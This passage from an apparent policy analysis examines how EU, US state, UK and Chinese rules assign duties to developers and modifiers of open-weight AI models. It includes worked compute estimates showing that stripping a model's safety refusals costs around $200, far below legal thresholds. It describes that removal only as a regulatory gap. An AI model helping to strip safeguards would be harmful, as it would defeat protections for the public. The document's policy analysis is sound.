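The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation and informing companies that build on the models. These providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let people use, change and redistribute the model without commercial restrictions. PPC Land explains that a developer loses the exemption if it charges commercial users under a second licence. It also loses the exemption if it collects personal data in return for access, unless it does so strictly for security and makes no commercial gain. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 places an extra condition on very large companies that offer the model as a service, so that model may not qualify even though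 anyone can download it.

The EU's exemption for open models does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model has the same duties, including managing the model's risks, as a company that keeps its weights private.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another developer's model could take on a provider's duties if they change it enough. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the main test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

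Removing safeguards takes far less. Suppose A's model has 70 billion weights and A trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total is

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. In 2023 a team removed most of the safeguards from a model of this size for under $200. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, $200 pays for 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds:

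360,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.44 × 10²⁰ operations

B would have to do about 14,600 times as much work to reach the threshold, at a cost of some $2.9 million.

If B does not know how much computation A used, B should, according to Freshfields, use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

| What B knows about the original | Threshold for becoming a provider | Multiple of B's $200 of work |
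|---|---|---|
| It took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | About 14,600 |
| Its computation is unknown, and it has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 23,000 |
| Its computation is unknown, and it has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | About 230 |

The main test could still be a problem for B, because removing the refusals of a model capable enough to pose a systemic risk could greatly increase that risk with very little computation. CMS calls the one-third figure indicative, which leaves some room to treat B as a provider. But B could rely on the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold.

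The amount of computation used to modify a model is a reasonable guide to whether somebody has given it new abilities, which usually takes a lot of training, but not to whether they have made it more dangerous by removing a safeguard. A company that spent $3 million retraining A's model to be safer could become a provider, while B would not. The high threshold spares firms that fine-tune a model on medical notes from paperwork designed for large developers. The Commission could keep that protection and still require anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a systemic-risk model to disclose it.

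Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would owe duties only for the modification, not the whole model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A hobbyist who gave the modified model away outside any commercial activity would not be placing it on the market.

C's duties depend on what its product does. The AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems might apply to a health app that counts as a medical device. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that Regulation 2026/1744, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of these rules. The rules for AI in medical devices will not apply until August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The amendments left the duties on general-purpose models in place and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role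 in enforcement.

### California's vetoed bill

California came close to making developers responsible for some altered versions of their models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model or its derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

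Under the bill, somebody who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of the result only after spending more than $10 million and using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Below that threshold, the result was still a derivative of the original model, and the original developer had to consider its risks before release. If A's model had been large enough, A's duties would therefore have covered the version B made with $200 of work.

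The bill required developers to take reasonable care, which is less than a guarantee, but opponents objected that nobody can guarantee what strangers will do with a model. Their worry was fair for derivatives. Many people also feared that developers would have to be able to shut down their models, which would have been impossible for published weights. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After further amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

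Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he then convened a group of experts to work out a different policy. Wiener's next bill drew on their work and became law a year after the veto. The new law relies mainly on transparency and has no rule about derivatives.

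### Three state laws

That law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York and Illinois have since copied much of its wording. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and its main requirements begin in 2028.

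All three laws cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model in the example above was trained with about a sixteenth as many. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

None of the laws exempts open-weight models. They define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing the weights. Before or when it deploys a model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks, the results and how far outsiders took part. It must also have a written framework that describes how it assesses dangerous abilities, reduces the risks and reviews the evidence before deciding to release a model. Illinois will require the framework starting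 in 2028.

The laws do not expressly require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, but a regulator could argue that they imply this requirement. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's deployment of a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster, and deployment includes giving the model to others to modify. A developer that assessed only the version with its refusals intact would be ignoring their removal, the most foreseeable modification. However, each developer writes its own framework, so a regulator may find it easier to penalise a developer for violating its framework than for writing one that commits it to too little.

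For this purpose, a disaster is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. D's overdose is far too small to qualify. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could get in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This marginal-risk test has a useful limit, since a developer can cite textbooks and websites but not another company's AI model. Seven developers who each published a slightly more dangerous model could not excuse themselves by citing one another.

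### Derivatives under the state laws

Altering a frontier model would not make B a frontier developer in California or New York. Both states count the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use" to train the model, and B used almost none. The original training run would count towards A's total, not B's.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is less explicitly worded. It covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model using computing power" above the threshold. The most natural reading still excludes B, because B's own training used so little computing power.

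The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, would have stated that a model's original developer is not the developer of a version created by an unaffiliated person. That person would have counted as a frontier developer only if they met the definition with respect to the new version. The bill no longer contained this clause when it passed the Senate.

Removing the clause doesn't make A responsible for B's version, since A's duties concern A's own models either way. But a regulator can now more easily argue that A's risk assessment should have covered predictable modifications, because no sentence in the law excludes derivatives from A's role.

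The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not prevent a large developer from arguing that another person or factor may be responsible for a harm. The Act does not decide whether that argument should succeed, and the developer must still publish its risk assessment. An earlier version of the bill was more lenient. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, whereas the final law refers to a foreseeable risk to which the developer materially contributes.

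All three laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, but the definition is hard to apply to open-weight models. One kind of incident is the "unauthorized" modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If A published its model under a permissive licence, it authorised B's changes in advance, so an injury caused by B's version might not count. A would still have to report a catastrophe if it learned of one.

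| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does publishing weights count as deployment? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does cheap removal of safeguards make B a frontier developer? | No | No | Probably not |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations by a large developer | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million for each later one |

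Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report incidents, but the main penalty provisions apply only to large developers.

### What an audit would check

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits of developers. The audits start in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. California's legislature dropped a requirement for annual audits that was in an earlier draft of its bill. Those audits would have started in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

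The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and it must have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material failure to comply. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move beyond transparency towards independent verification.

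An auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. If A commits in its framework to testing the model with its refusals removed, the auditor can check whether it did. But if the framework covers only the published version, A might pass without anyone having tested an altered one. Audits would be much more useful for open-weight models if Illinois required frameworks to cover foreseeable modifications.

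Employees might expose such a gap sooner than an auditor would. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee at A who saw alarming results from an altered model could report them to the attorney general before A published the weights. New York's Act has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

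### Laws aimed at altered models

A few laws target what a model is made to do, so they can apply no matter how little computation the modifier used. The clearest examples concern sexual images of children. The evidence that people use altered open-weight models to cause harm is strongest for these images.

The British government proposed an offence of this kind in its Crime and Policing Bill. As introduced in February 2025, the bill made it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition of an image generator included electronic information, which would cover a file of model weights. Someone who fine-tuned an ordinary image model for this purpose, or kept a copy of the resulting model, could therefore commit the offence without generating any images.

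The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act take a similar approach, adding two prohibitions. The National Law Review describes these as covering systems designed to generate or manipulate realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how regulators will use them against people who publish altered models.

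Laws like these can shift responsibility to the modifier because they depend on the purpose of the altered system. The developer of a general image model has not designed it for abuse merely because somebody could adapt it for that purpose. Someone who does adapt it for abuse is not exempt because they used less computing power than a set threshold.

The approach would be much harder to extend to B's chatbot. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to own a generator of child abuse images, whereas a language model that doesn't refuse requests has many uses, including legitimate ones. An offence covering such models would need to target specific conduct, such as supplying a model in order to help people make weapons, and prosecutors would often struggle to prove that intention.

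### Chinese guidance

Many leading open-weight developers are in China, so its rules affect models used worldwide. TC260, the committee that drafts the country's cybersecurity standards, has recommended that developers and open-source communities work together more closely. Tse and colleagues report that the committee wants them to strengthen rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and clarify who has which security obligations.

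This comes closer to dividing responsibility by control than anything in the American state laws, because it gives a role to the open-source community as well as the developer. But it is a recommendation, and it asks people to clarify their obligations without setting them.

China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply mainly to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. They would cover C if it launched its app there. They have much less effect on B, who publishes a file but runs no service, or on a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and alters it in its own country.

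### US federal proposals

The United States has no federal law that requires a developer to test an open-weight model before publishing it. Federal policy has also favoured open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged American companies to publish open models.

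Khawam explains that the government's June 2026 order required Anthropic to have a licence before giving any foreign person access to its hosted models Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A developer that had already published its weights could not have shut off access this way. An export order can stop a release, but after the release it can affect only what the developer still controls, such as new versions or technical help.

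Federal proposals differ. The White House wants Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct. That might have little effect on the three state laws, which penalise developers for their own failures to publish, report or keep their promises. But it would rule out a new state law that made a developer responsible for crimes committed with someone else's modified version of its model. A broader federal law could displace the state laws altogether, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it.

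Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing would do more than the AI LEAD Act to address the lack of legal duties before a model's release. The Act comes closer to covering people who modify models, but it mainly deals with compensation after an injury. If someone removes a model's safeguards and gives the modified model away, neither proposal would clearly require them to test or label it.

### Who has no duty yet

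People who remove safeguards with little computing power are the most obvious group not covered by the EU's rules for general-purpose models or the three state laws. The start-up in Palo Alto that sold access to an altered GLM-5.3 is an example. Removing the model's refusals would not normally take enough computing power to bring the company near the EU's one-third threshold or the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Ordinary criminal and consumer law still applied to the company, but these AI laws did not require it to test the altered model or warn the public about it.

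Hosts also fall outside the main duties, because they neither train the models nor place them on the market under their own names. In Europe, the Digital Services Act separately requires platforms such as Hugging Face to deal with reports of illegal content. But a language model that no longer refuses requests is usually legal, so this requirement rarely applies.

Some original developers also have no duties under the state laws. A small company could publish a dangerous model without being covered if training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This is becoming more plausible with mixture-of-experts models, which need less computation for their size. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year and take advice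 from the open-source community, among others. The department can recommend a different threshold, but only the legislature can adopt it.
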